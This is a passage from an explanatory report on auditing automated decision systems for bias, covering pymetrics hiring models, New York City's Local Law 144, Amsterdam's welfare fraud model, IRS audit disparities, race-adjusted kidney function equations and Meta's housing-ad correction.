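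Combining positions by broad occupation hid most of the adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering then had ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. When the researchers compared applicants by sex alone, they found little adverse impact, with 17 positions affecting women and one affecting men. Splitting the racial groups by sex gave similar results for men and women. Among Asian applicants, for example, 6.7% of positions had adverse impact against women and 5.2% against men.

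The uncorrected figures may still matter to an employer in a dispute. The correction makes sense for judging a vendor's whole output, but the researchers note that an agency could investigate a single employer whose job failed the uncorrected test.

#### Rejection everywhere

Using one vendor for many jobs also means that the same people can be rejected repeatedly. Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations. If each application had an independent 42% chance of rejection, roughly the average, about 3% would have got none. Of the people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got none, but that is only about 20 of 522 people.

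For comparison, the researchers used the experiment with 83,000 invented applications mentioned earlier, in which the employers did not share a screening system. The number of applicants whom every employer ignored was about what independent decisions would produce. The two data sets cover different kinds of jobs and different countries, among other differences, so the comparison is only suggestive.

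The researchers also ran 939 of the real applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But in a simulation where people applied to a realistic range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to cut the risk of being rejected every time to below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

#### Why the debiasing fell short

The study shows that debiasing each model did not prevent adverse impact in use. It can't show why, because the researchers did not see how pymetrics developed its models. The people whose data the company used for debiasing may have differed from those who later applied, and corrections can fail when the population changes. The researchers also had no versions of the models without debiasing, so the disparities might have been much worse without it.

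The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they couldn't establish whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. They did not see whom the employers hired. The results come from game-based tests that ended in 2022 and may not apply to software that reads résumés.

About 60% of the applicants had no recorded race. The researchers think this makes their totals too low, because they couldn't count affected people who hadn't stated their race, and they couldn't test positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated theirs. That seems right, but the true ratio for any single position could be higher or lower, because people who state their race may differ from people who don't.

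### When nobody recorded race

When an organisation can't ask applicants for their race, auditors in the United States often infer it from names and addresses, as the lending platform described earlier did. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames with census figures on neighbourhoods:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

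Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and that an applicant's neighbourhood is home to one in 10,000 of the country's white residents and four in 10,000 of its Black residents. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each group gives relative weights of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black. The estimated chance that the applicant is Black is therefore 1.6 / (0.6 + 1.6), or 73%.

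The calculation assumes that, within a racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. It also treats applicants as typical of their neighbourhood's residents. It can be wrong about people who took a spouse's surname, were adopted or have parents of different races. Many Black and white Americans share the same surnames, so for them the calculation relies heavily on the address and works poorly in racially mixed areas.

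Random errors in assigning people to groups make a disparity look smaller. Suppose a fifth of the people the auditor places in each group really belong to the other. For the employer that interviews 60% of white and 45% of Black applicants, the measured rates would be 57% and 48%. The impact ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.84, enough to pass the four-fifths rule.

Errors in inferred race can instead exaggerate a disparity when they depend on where applicants live. At Dana's lender, 160 of 200 minority applicants and 200 of 800 majority applicants live in the northern postcode. If the lender refuses 30% of northerners and 20% of everyone else, whatever their ethnicity, the true refusal rates are 28% for the minority and 22.5% for the majority. An auditor who crudely classed all northerners as minority and everyone else as majority would report rates of 30% and 20%, a gap nearly double the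 real one. Auditors can get some idea of the size and direction of such errors by comparing the inferred groups with the answers of applicants who stated their race.

An auditor can avoid guessing by calculating how much the missing data could matter. If x applicants have no recorded race, Gerchick and colleagues put a group's true selection rate between

selected / (applied + x) and (selected + x) / (applied + x)

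Suppose another 50 people applied to the employer without stating their race. If all 50 were Black, the interview rate for Black applicants would be 90 / 250, or 36%, if none of the 50 got an interview, and 140 / 250, or 56%, if they all did. With the white rate held at 60%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.93. These are extreme cases, but the range is too wide for the employer to claim yet that it has passed.

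Another approach needs no group data at the start. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* used software that sorts people into clusters with similar characteristics and looks for clusters with unusually bad results. The software detected the disparity by migration background described earlier. Such a tool can identify a cluster to investigate, but somebody still has to find out who is in it and whether the pattern is more than chance.

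### Looking for the cause

When an audit finds a significant gap, the auditor should first check the data. Duplicate applications, withdrawn applications that the system recorded as rejections, and test accounts can distort a rate. The auditor should then find the step where the gap arises. In the employer's case, the software's gap of five points has a z of about 1.2, while the recruiters' gap of 15 points has a z of about 2.8, so the auditor should examine the recruiters' decisions first.

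The auditor can then compare only the applicants who meet the job's requirements. Suppose the employer requires a licence, and 130 of the white applicants and 100 of the Black applicants who passed the software have one. If the recruiters interviewed only licence holders, they chose 92% of the qualified white applicants and 90% of the qualified Black applicants. The recruiters applied the requirement evenly, so the remaining question, as in the earlier licence example, is whether the job needs the licence.

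If the gap comes from the software, the auditor can rerun it with one input removed at a time, as in the earlier example of the career-gap deduction, and check whether the label is biased. The same questions apply within subgroups, such as older Black women. Testing many small subgroups produces false alarms, so it helps to decide in advance which ones to test and to check any surprising result against the next few months of data.

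### New York City's audit law

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144 forbids employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law sets no pass mark. An employer may publish results showing that its tool selects one group at half the rate of another and keep using it, subject to other discrimination laws.

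#### What the audits measure

The audits cover sex, race and combinations of the two, but not age or disability. For software that selects people, the auditor reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For software that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, if 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, all of them could be men. The measure would be accurate only for an employer that takes exactly half its applicants.

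Auditors may also pool data from several employers and many jobs. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's worked example seems to merge all such data, so an audit that followed it could miss the kind of disparity they found at pymetrics. An employer might even publish an audit that includes no data from its own applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave other important choices to the auditor, including how to access the algorithm and how to interpret the evidence.

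Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, from 31 organisations. Three-quarters used data from real applicants. Some of the others used test data that could reveal nothing about the tool, such as scores from a random number generator. Several employers' reports on the same vendor's tools contained identical results, and readers couldn't tell how much of the data in each report came from the employer that published it.

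At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. In an earlier study, 96% of ratios were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because a typical report in that study contained about 30 ratios, so a small share of failures can affect many reports. Race data were again a weakness. Of the audits, 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and a few lacked it for most. Under the extreme assumptions described above, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it had no demographic data for the vast majority of the people the tools had assessed.

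#### Who complies

In the earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one, a situation the study calls "null compliance."

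Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but a published disparity could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim. The published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results, which makes them poor evidence about hiring software in general.

The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, and few applicants could know that they had something to complain about. In December 2025 an audit by the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local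 Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agency promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out bias audits under the law and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

Local Law 144 has produced information that nobody outside these companies had before, but that information isn't enough to tell whether hiring in the city has become fairer. A stronger law would require results for each job, a count of applicants with missing data, and a public register of audits. The register would stop employers from replacing last year's results with this year's at the same web address, which Gerchick and colleagues saw happen repeatedly.

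### Monitoring after launch

A yearly audit could leave a fault in place for months. Continuous monitoring means calculating the main figures every week or month. It works only if the organisation has a baseline, a limit that triggers action, and someone with the power to stop the system.

The baseline is a record of how the system behaved when it last passed a full audit. It should include each group's selection rate at every step, the number of applicants, the share with no recorded race or sex, and how often staff override the software. Without a baseline, a ratio of 0.85 in June is hard to interpret. It would be a warning if January's ratio was 0.97 and an improvement if it was 0.80. The employer should also record the software version and the date of every change, so it can trace a sudden shift to its cause.

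A limit that is too strict gives reviewers too many false alarms, and one that is too loose misses harm. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) recommends calibrating the limit for each deployment, after finding that a limit tuned on one dataset worked poorly on another. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. If nothing is wrong, an employer that runs the z-test every month with a limit of 1.96 has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A limit of 3 reduces that to about 3%.

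The stricter standard of proof misses smaller gaps. With 200 people in each group and selection rates near 50%, a real gap of eight points produces a z of about 1.6 in a typical month. Over four months the groups grow to 800 each and z rises to about 3.2. An employer can therefore apply the limit of 3 to the monthly figures and also to a running total, which will pick up a slow drift. Some problems shouldn't wait for a statistical test. If a language model suddenly refuses to assess a third of the résumés, someone should investigate that day.

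The person who receives the alarm needs written authority to suspend the system without the agreement of the team that depends on it. Someone whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly is a poor choice for this role. The employer also needs a manual process to switch to. Otherwise, suspending the software will also stop recruitment, and managers will put off the decision.

Employers that rent their software need these arrangements in the contract, including access to results for their own jobs and notice before the vendor changes a model. Bana told Dunham that the hiring firm bears the legal risk, although vendors may have to share it after the Workday case. The employer should also keep enough information to find the people a faulty system rejected, because fixing the system helps only later applicants. If the jobs they applied for are still open, recruiters can review their applications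 again.

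## Results in public services and health care

Public agencies seldom let outsiders evaluate a decision system in use. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service, notes that there is plenty of research on such systems but comparatively few independent evaluations of deployed ones. Amsterdam's welfare office, the US tax agency and the US transplant system are exceptions, because outsiders could follow what happened after someone found a disparity and tried to remove it.

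### Amsterdam's welfare check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

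The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not nationality, sex, age or postcode. The label recorded whether an application had deserved investigation, which the city admitted was open to interpretation. An advisory council that included welfare recipients persuaded the city to drop some variables, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

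Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, so that wrongful investigations would burden each group equally. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results by nationality. The reporters obtained the code and had the city run their tests on the real data.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
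| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but flags against Dutch applicants were wrong more often. Compas produced the same pattern, and base rates again partly explain it. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch and 47% of the Dutch applicants in the test data deserved investigation. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare, so the people in the test data were very different from ordinary applicants.

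The city next ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before replacing them. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

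To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data by nationality, giving more weight to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants who hadn't. Afterwards, the two groups had almost the same false positive share. The city didn't try to correct the gap between men and women, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had widened. Still, internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a live pilot.

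The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in mid-2023. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. Some team members had wanted another 12 months to improve it. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

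### Why the pilot went wrong

The model flagged too many applicants because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, which made its scores too high for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The correction for nationality may have been too strong. The city calculated its weights from people whom staff had already chosen to investigate, and if the link between nationality and errors is weaker among all applicants, those weights would push Western applicants' scores too high. But this doesn't explain the change in bias between men and women, because the city never corrected for sex, and the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often in tests before the pilot. Something else probably changed too, such as the mix of applicants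 or the standards of the staff who checked the flags.

Chance could also have played a part, and the 22% figure alone isn't enough to tell whether it did. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. Then z would be 1.4, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If both rates were twice as high, the women's rate would still be 22% higher than the men's, but z would be 2.1 and chance would be a much less likely explanation.

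The published accounts disagree about whether the city had anything to compare the model with. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, while the Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed the same applications. The City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, suggests how both could be partly right. Enforcement staff checked the applications the model flagged, but the entry doesn't mention a caseworker making a separate first selection. Without that selection, the city couldn't know how caseworkers would have handled the same applicants.

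Stopping the pilot was reasonable because the model had met none of the aims set for it. But the city went back to caseworkers whose own bias it had already measured, and by mid-2025 it had postponed a promised report on that bias several times.

### Does narrowing one gap always widen another?

The theorems described earlier rule out closing all the gaps between groups completely, but they leave room to narrow one without widening the others. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it says that, if base rates differ, reducing a model's bias by one definition is mathematically guaranteed to increase it by another.

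The claim can be checked against the first model's figures. The table shows the gaps between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants, in percentage points, after two hypothetical changes. The first change halves the number of wrongful flags and missed cases in both groups. The second cancels a randomly chosen fifth of the flags against non-Dutch applicants.

| Gap in | First model | Half as many mistakes | A fifth of non-Dutch flags cancelled |
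|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 18.5 | 15.6 | 7.9 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 6.3 | 1.1 | 6.3 |

Halving the mistakes narrows every gap. Cancelling flags widens none of the gaps in the table, because it removes the same proportion of correct and incorrect flags, and it doesn't require a better model. It would be a bad policy, since it treats people differently by nationality and misses more real errors, but it disproves the claim for these measures.

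In Amsterdam, as the reporters said, the gap in how often flags were wrong grew substantially as the gap in false positives shrank. Reweighing moved mistakes from one group to another without adding information about the applicants, and trade-offs are common in that situation.

### Racial disparity in US tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, doesn't record taxpayers' race, so it can't use race to choose whom to audit. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. They gave a range because they had to infer race from their data, which covered more than 148 million tax returns and about 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year (Stanford HAI, 2023). Because audits are rare, the gap was small in absolute terms, at 0.81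 to 1.24 percentage points in the working paper that *Procedurally Taxing* describes.

*Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, cites an academic estimate that 78% of the disparity came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for workers on low and moderate incomes. Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but faced 43% of EITC audits, Nonprofit Quarterly reports. A Black claimant was therefore about 2.8 times as likely to be audited as a non-Black claimant, so differences in who claims the credit don't fully explain the disparity.

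#### How race-blind selection produced the gap

The main cause was the choice of what to look for. Suppose the IRS can audit only one of two claimants. The first wrongly claims $3,000 for a nephew who lived elsewhere for most of the year. The second is self-employed and hides income, underpaying by $8,000, of which only $1,000 is overclaimed credit. Software that looks for overclaimed credits will pick the first, while software that looks for any unpaid tax will pick the second.

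The IRS gave priority to overclaimed credits. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that auditing the same number of EITC claimants, but targeting all underreported tax, would reduce the Black share of audits and detect more noncompliance. Changing the target would change who gets selected, as with the hospital software that predicted cost. But each audit would cost more, because checking a business's accounts takes longer than checking where a child lives.

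Cost mattered to the IRS. Its budget fell by more than 22% between 2010 and 2021, and it lost many of the senior staff who handled complex audits, according to the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024). EITC audits are simpler, and the agency does many of them by mail.

Incomplete records made the disparity worse. The IRS checks claims against Social Security Administration birth records, which more often lack the father's Social Security number when he is Black or Hispanic, so an honest claim can look doubtful. The eligibility rules also contribute, because a married person can claim a stepchild but an unmarried person can't claim a partner's child, and Black Americans have lower marriage rates. The IRS can look for better data, but only Congress can change those rules.

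The IRS also counted an audit as having found a problem if the taxpayer didn't reply, which could reinforce the pattern. Suppose 100 audits of one type of return find 60 real errors, while 100 audits of another type find 40 and get no reply from 30 others. The IRS would count 70 successes for the second type and might audit more of those returns the next year, although it had confirmed fewer errors. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond to its letters. GAO also found that some risk scores in the selection system varied by sex and hadn't changed since 2001.

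The agency partly blamed dishonest tax preparers, but the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity said it couldn't verify that explanation. According to the agency, Black taxpayers made up 26% of EITC claimants who used a high-risk preparer and 20% of all EITC claimants. That difference is far too small to account for an audit rate nearly three times as high.

#### What the IRS changed

In 2024 the IRS introduced a new scoring model for EITC returns and prepared to test two machine-learning models. One would be tested against the existing system at finding ineligible claims. The other is meant to detect overstated business expenses among self-employed people who claim credits, which is closer to the target that Elzayn and colleagues proposed. The agency also cut the number of EITC audits it started by 53%, from 183,607 to 86,521 in fiscal year 2024.

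The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed these changes in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (May 2025). The review found that the IRS had no results yet and had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity. The IRS had done a preliminary analysis of the new scoring model, but said it would be premature to report findings before most of the audits had closed. It expected preliminary results from the business-expense pilot in June 2025. The other pilot was due to start in the 2025 fiscal year and produce results about a year later. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

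The fall in EITC audits benefits people who would have been audited, but it doesn't show that selection has become fairer. If EITC audits still caused 78% of the gap, as in 2014, cutting them by 53% for all groups would reduce the overall gap by about 41%, even if Black claimants remained 2.8 times as likely as other claimants to be audited. The division that runs these audits also more than doubled its other audits, which could widen or narrow the gap. The IRS would need to report audit rates among EITC claimants separately to show whether its new models have helped.

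IRS officials told TIGTA that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit. That is a sensible aim, but TIGTA said it was unclear how the IRS would measure noncompliance by race. Like the benefits office described earlier, the IRS would need random checks to measure it.

### Restored waiting time for kidney transplants

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The estimate, called eGFR, falls as kidney function declines. From 1999, a widely used equation gave Black patients a higher eGFR than other patients with the same creatinine level. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) traces this adjustment to studies with few Black patients and a false theory about differences in creatinine levels. Race-based equations raised Black patients' eGFR by about 16% to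 18%, according to HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*.

The adjustment mattered because US patients who aren't yet on dialysis start to accrue waiting time for a transplant only when their eGFR falls to 20. If a Black patient's result was 18 before the adjustment, multiplying it by 1.16 would raise it to 20.9, and the patient would accrue no waiting time. A patient of another race with the same blood test, age and sex would already be accruing it. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that estimates without the race adjustment reached 20 sooner.

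The equation was a fixed clinical formula with a handful of inputs, so its correction provides little evidence about whether corrections to a machine-learning model will work. A formula's past errors are also much easier to correct, because a transplant centre can put an old blood test into the new equation and find out when the patient should have qualified. Amsterdam had no comparable way to identify which past applicants its caseworkers should not have investigated.

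In July 2022 the national transplant network, OPTN, banned equations that include race. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that this didn't help Black patients who were already on the waiting list. A second policy followed in January 2023 to remedy this past harm, and it had to take race into account even though the new equation doesn't. It required every transplant centre to search its records for Black candidates who would have qualified sooner under a race-neutral equation, and to backdate their waiting time.

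#### What happened to transplant rates

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues (2026) compared transplant rates before and after the second policy. HealthDay (2026) reports that their analysis covered 181,314 candidates, 31.1% of them Black. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received an adjustment, with a median gain of 1.7 years, which is large when the average wait is three to five years. Of those candidates, 7,484 got a kidney during the study period.

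When the policy began, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. The rate for other candidates rose by 0.6, which was not statistically significant. Afterwards, both rates fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month.

The decline was the same in both groups, so Black candidates kept their gain relative to everyone else, though some accounts describe the decline as the effect fading. At that pace, it would take more than four years to cancel the initial jump. A one-off correction should still matter less over time, as the patients who received it get their transplants and leave the list. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive that the policy had repaid a historical debt, and that getting onto the list remains the challenge.

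The increase came in transplants from deceased donors, which depend on a patient's place in the queue. HCPLive reports no significant change in transplants from living donors, which generally don't depend on it. This difference also supports the view that the restored waiting time caused the increase.

It is less certain that other patients lost nothing under the policy. Their transplant rate didn't fall significantly, but the total number of transplants was rising, and they might have received more of the additional kidneys without the policy. That wouldn't make the policy unfair, since the adjusted patients were getting back time they had lost under the old equation.

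#### Why so few candidates received an adjustment

Khazanchi told The Philadelphia Inquirer that fewer than one in three Black candidates received extra time. The totals above suggest about 37%, so the two figures probably use different counts of candidates. Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*, reports that a separate study by Jesse Schold found adjustments for 32% of Black candidates' listings.

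Some candidates had no earlier test results to correct, or could not document them. Patients who first learn of kidney disease when their kidneys fail have no earlier blood tests to recalculate. Others were tested years ago in a different health system, and some transplant centres had more staff to look for those records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* counted 274 eligible Black patients at one centre. Of these, 109 received an adjustment and 104 lacked the required laboratory records. Most of the rest had already left the list or received a transplant.

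Schold points out that patients with better access to care probably had more old test results, so the policy may have helped least those whom the health system had served worst. Nobody knows how many candidates deserved an adjustment, so the share who got one doesn't measure how well the policy worked.

### What each design can prove

A before-and-after comparison can make a policy look more effective than it was. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared patients listed in the year before the July 2022 ban with those listed in the year after. Black candidates' chance of receiving a deceased donor's kidney within a year rose from 23.7% to 26.9%. But the chance for Asian candidates, whose results the old equation had never raised, rose about as much, from 18.0% to 21.3%. Deaths on the waiting list also fell in every group. The second policy began halfway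 through the later year, so the report can't separate its effects from those of the ban.

Khazanchi and colleagues had a stronger design because they looked for a sudden change at a known date and checked whether other candidates had the same change. A slow trend, such as a growing supply of kidneys, is unlikely to cause a jump in only one group. The jump could still have come from another event that affected only Black candidates at about the same time, and the ban on race-based equations had started just six months earlier. The study is good evidence that the policy raised transplant rates, but the size of the effect is less certain.

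Elzayn and colleagues showed that a disparity existed and estimated how a different target would change it. Their estimate uses past returns, so it can't show how taxpayers and their preparers would respond to new audit rules. The IRS could find out by randomly assigning similar returns to the old and new selection models, then comparing who is audited and what the audits find. Changing the model and halving the number of audits in the same year makes it harder to isolate the effect of either.

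Amsterdam's pilot could show that the model fell short of its aims, but not why it did. The city could have divided incoming applications at random between the model and the caseworkers, and investigated a small random sample of the applications that neither had flagged. The pilot would also have had to run longer. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the city would have needed about 3,200 applicants of each sex in the model's half of the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. That is four times as many applications as the whole pilot processed.

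## Results in lending, hiring and online platforms

Companies can test changes more easily than public agencies because an online service can show two versions to many thousands of people at once. Companies also choose which results to publish. A gap between groups may narrow because of a fairness correction, or because automation alone took the decision away from someone who was treating the groups differently.

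### Meta's housing ads

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its software used protected characteristics to help decide who saw housing ads on Facebook. Meta settled within days, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The company paid a $115,054 penalty, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed, and agreed to build a correction called the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

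An advertiser chooses an audience, but Meta's software chooses who in that audience sees the ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how VRS intervenes. It counts impressions, meaning each time an ad appears to somebody. For each group, it compares the group's share of this ad's impressions with its share of all the ads that the eligible audience saw in the past 30 days:

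variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each get 50% of the eligible audience's impressions, but women get 60% of the impressions for one ad, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%. That is the share of the ad's impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the 50/50 split.

VRS moves them by changing bids. Whenever a space for an ad opens up, Meta holds an auction, and each ad's value is

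bid × estimated chance of a click or other response + quality score

Suppose the bid for a housing ad is 2, the viewer has a 5% chance of clicking and the quality score is 0.02. The ad's value is 0.12, so it loses to a rival ad worth 0.13. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.2, the value rises to 0.14 and the ad wins. VRS doesn't receive the viewer's race or sex. It uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance figures to predict whether raising or lowering the bid would reduce the variance. To measure variance by race, Meta estimates race from surnames and postal areas, as described earlier.

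The settlement set targets for the share of housing ads that had to stay within a limit. These are the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, with the results from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Limit on variance | Target share of ads | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
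| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

#### Three ways of checking the same system

Guidehouse, a consultancy, was the settlement's independent reviewer. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and got exactly the same figures. It also tested Meta's method on artificial data and found that the variance depended partly on how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group. The review is good evidence that Meta met its targets, but it couldn't measure how much VRS helped because it had no housing ads delivered without VRS for comparison.

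*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Meta's technical paper, reports significant improvements in simulations and live tests. But Meta's engineers judged success by the same variance measure that the system was designed to reduce.

Imana and colleagues had no access to Meta's data, so they bought ads. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, spending $20 on each ad, and labelled one of each pair as housing so that VRS would apply. The ads were for things other than housing, such as golf, a hair product and university courses, because Meta may reject a housing ad that lacks the label. All 18 ads tested for race had a variance above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it, and 15 of them fell below 5%. There was less to correct for sex, since 15 of 18 ads were already below 5% without VRS.

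The size of the improvement is less certain than the direction. Outsiders can't see the eligible shares, so the researchers estimated them from the average delivery of the VRS ads. Ads with similar delivery will always look close to their own average, even if that average is a poor estimate of the eligible shares.

For the same budget, ads with VRS also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more per person reached. Neither Meta's variance figures nor the official review measured these effects. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw the ad with VRS, which is the levelling down described earlier. The researchers showed the two ads in each pair to different audiences to stop them competing with each other, so some of these differences may reflect other advertisers' bids. They also tried an alternative based on splitting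 an ad's budget, which reached more people in every group and cost less than VRS, so the extra expense seems to come from Meta's design.

#### What the targets leave out

The targets count impressions, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would score as perfectly equal. They also weight every ad equally, whatever its size. Under the 10% limit for race, Meta may leave 19% of ads uncorrected. Imana and colleagues calculated from a sample of political ads that the largest 19% could account for 79% of all impressions.

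There is no evidence that Meta exploited this. Guidehouse's figures are weak evidence against it, since 85.5% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the 10% limit for race, compared with 83.8% of all ads with at least 300. There could still be a problem among the very largest campaigns, which a separate target for large advertisers would rule out.

Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, where no court enforces a target, and the results look worse than for housing ads. Without VRS, Black users made up 60% to 65% of the audience for a hair-product ad. Their share fell to 43% or 44% when the ad was labelled as a housing ad, but only to between 55% and 60% when it was labelled as a job or credit ad. This test used one ad and three audiences, so it provides only limited evidence. Ebadolahi (2025) adds in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that VRS covers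 only race and sex, not disability, national origin or combinations of characteristics.

None of these checks followed people who saw the ads, so it is unknown whether VRS helped anyone find a home. It is also unclear what has happened to VRS recently. Meta had to report every four months, but the Justice Department's page, last updated in January 2025, lists no review after the one for mid-2024. Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* showed no early end to it as of November 2025.

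### LinkedIn's candidate rankings

LinkedIn sells a search tool that ranks candidates who meet a recruiter's requirements by how likely they are to be hired. In 2018 LinkedIn added a correction that makes the ranking reflect the shares of men and women among everyone who matched the search.

The rule applies all the way down the list. If 40% of the matching candidates are women, at least one of the first three results must be a woman, at least two of the first five and at least four of the first ten. The software fills each place with the highest-scoring remaining candidate the rule allows. It must use each candidate's gender to do this, so the ranking is group-aware.

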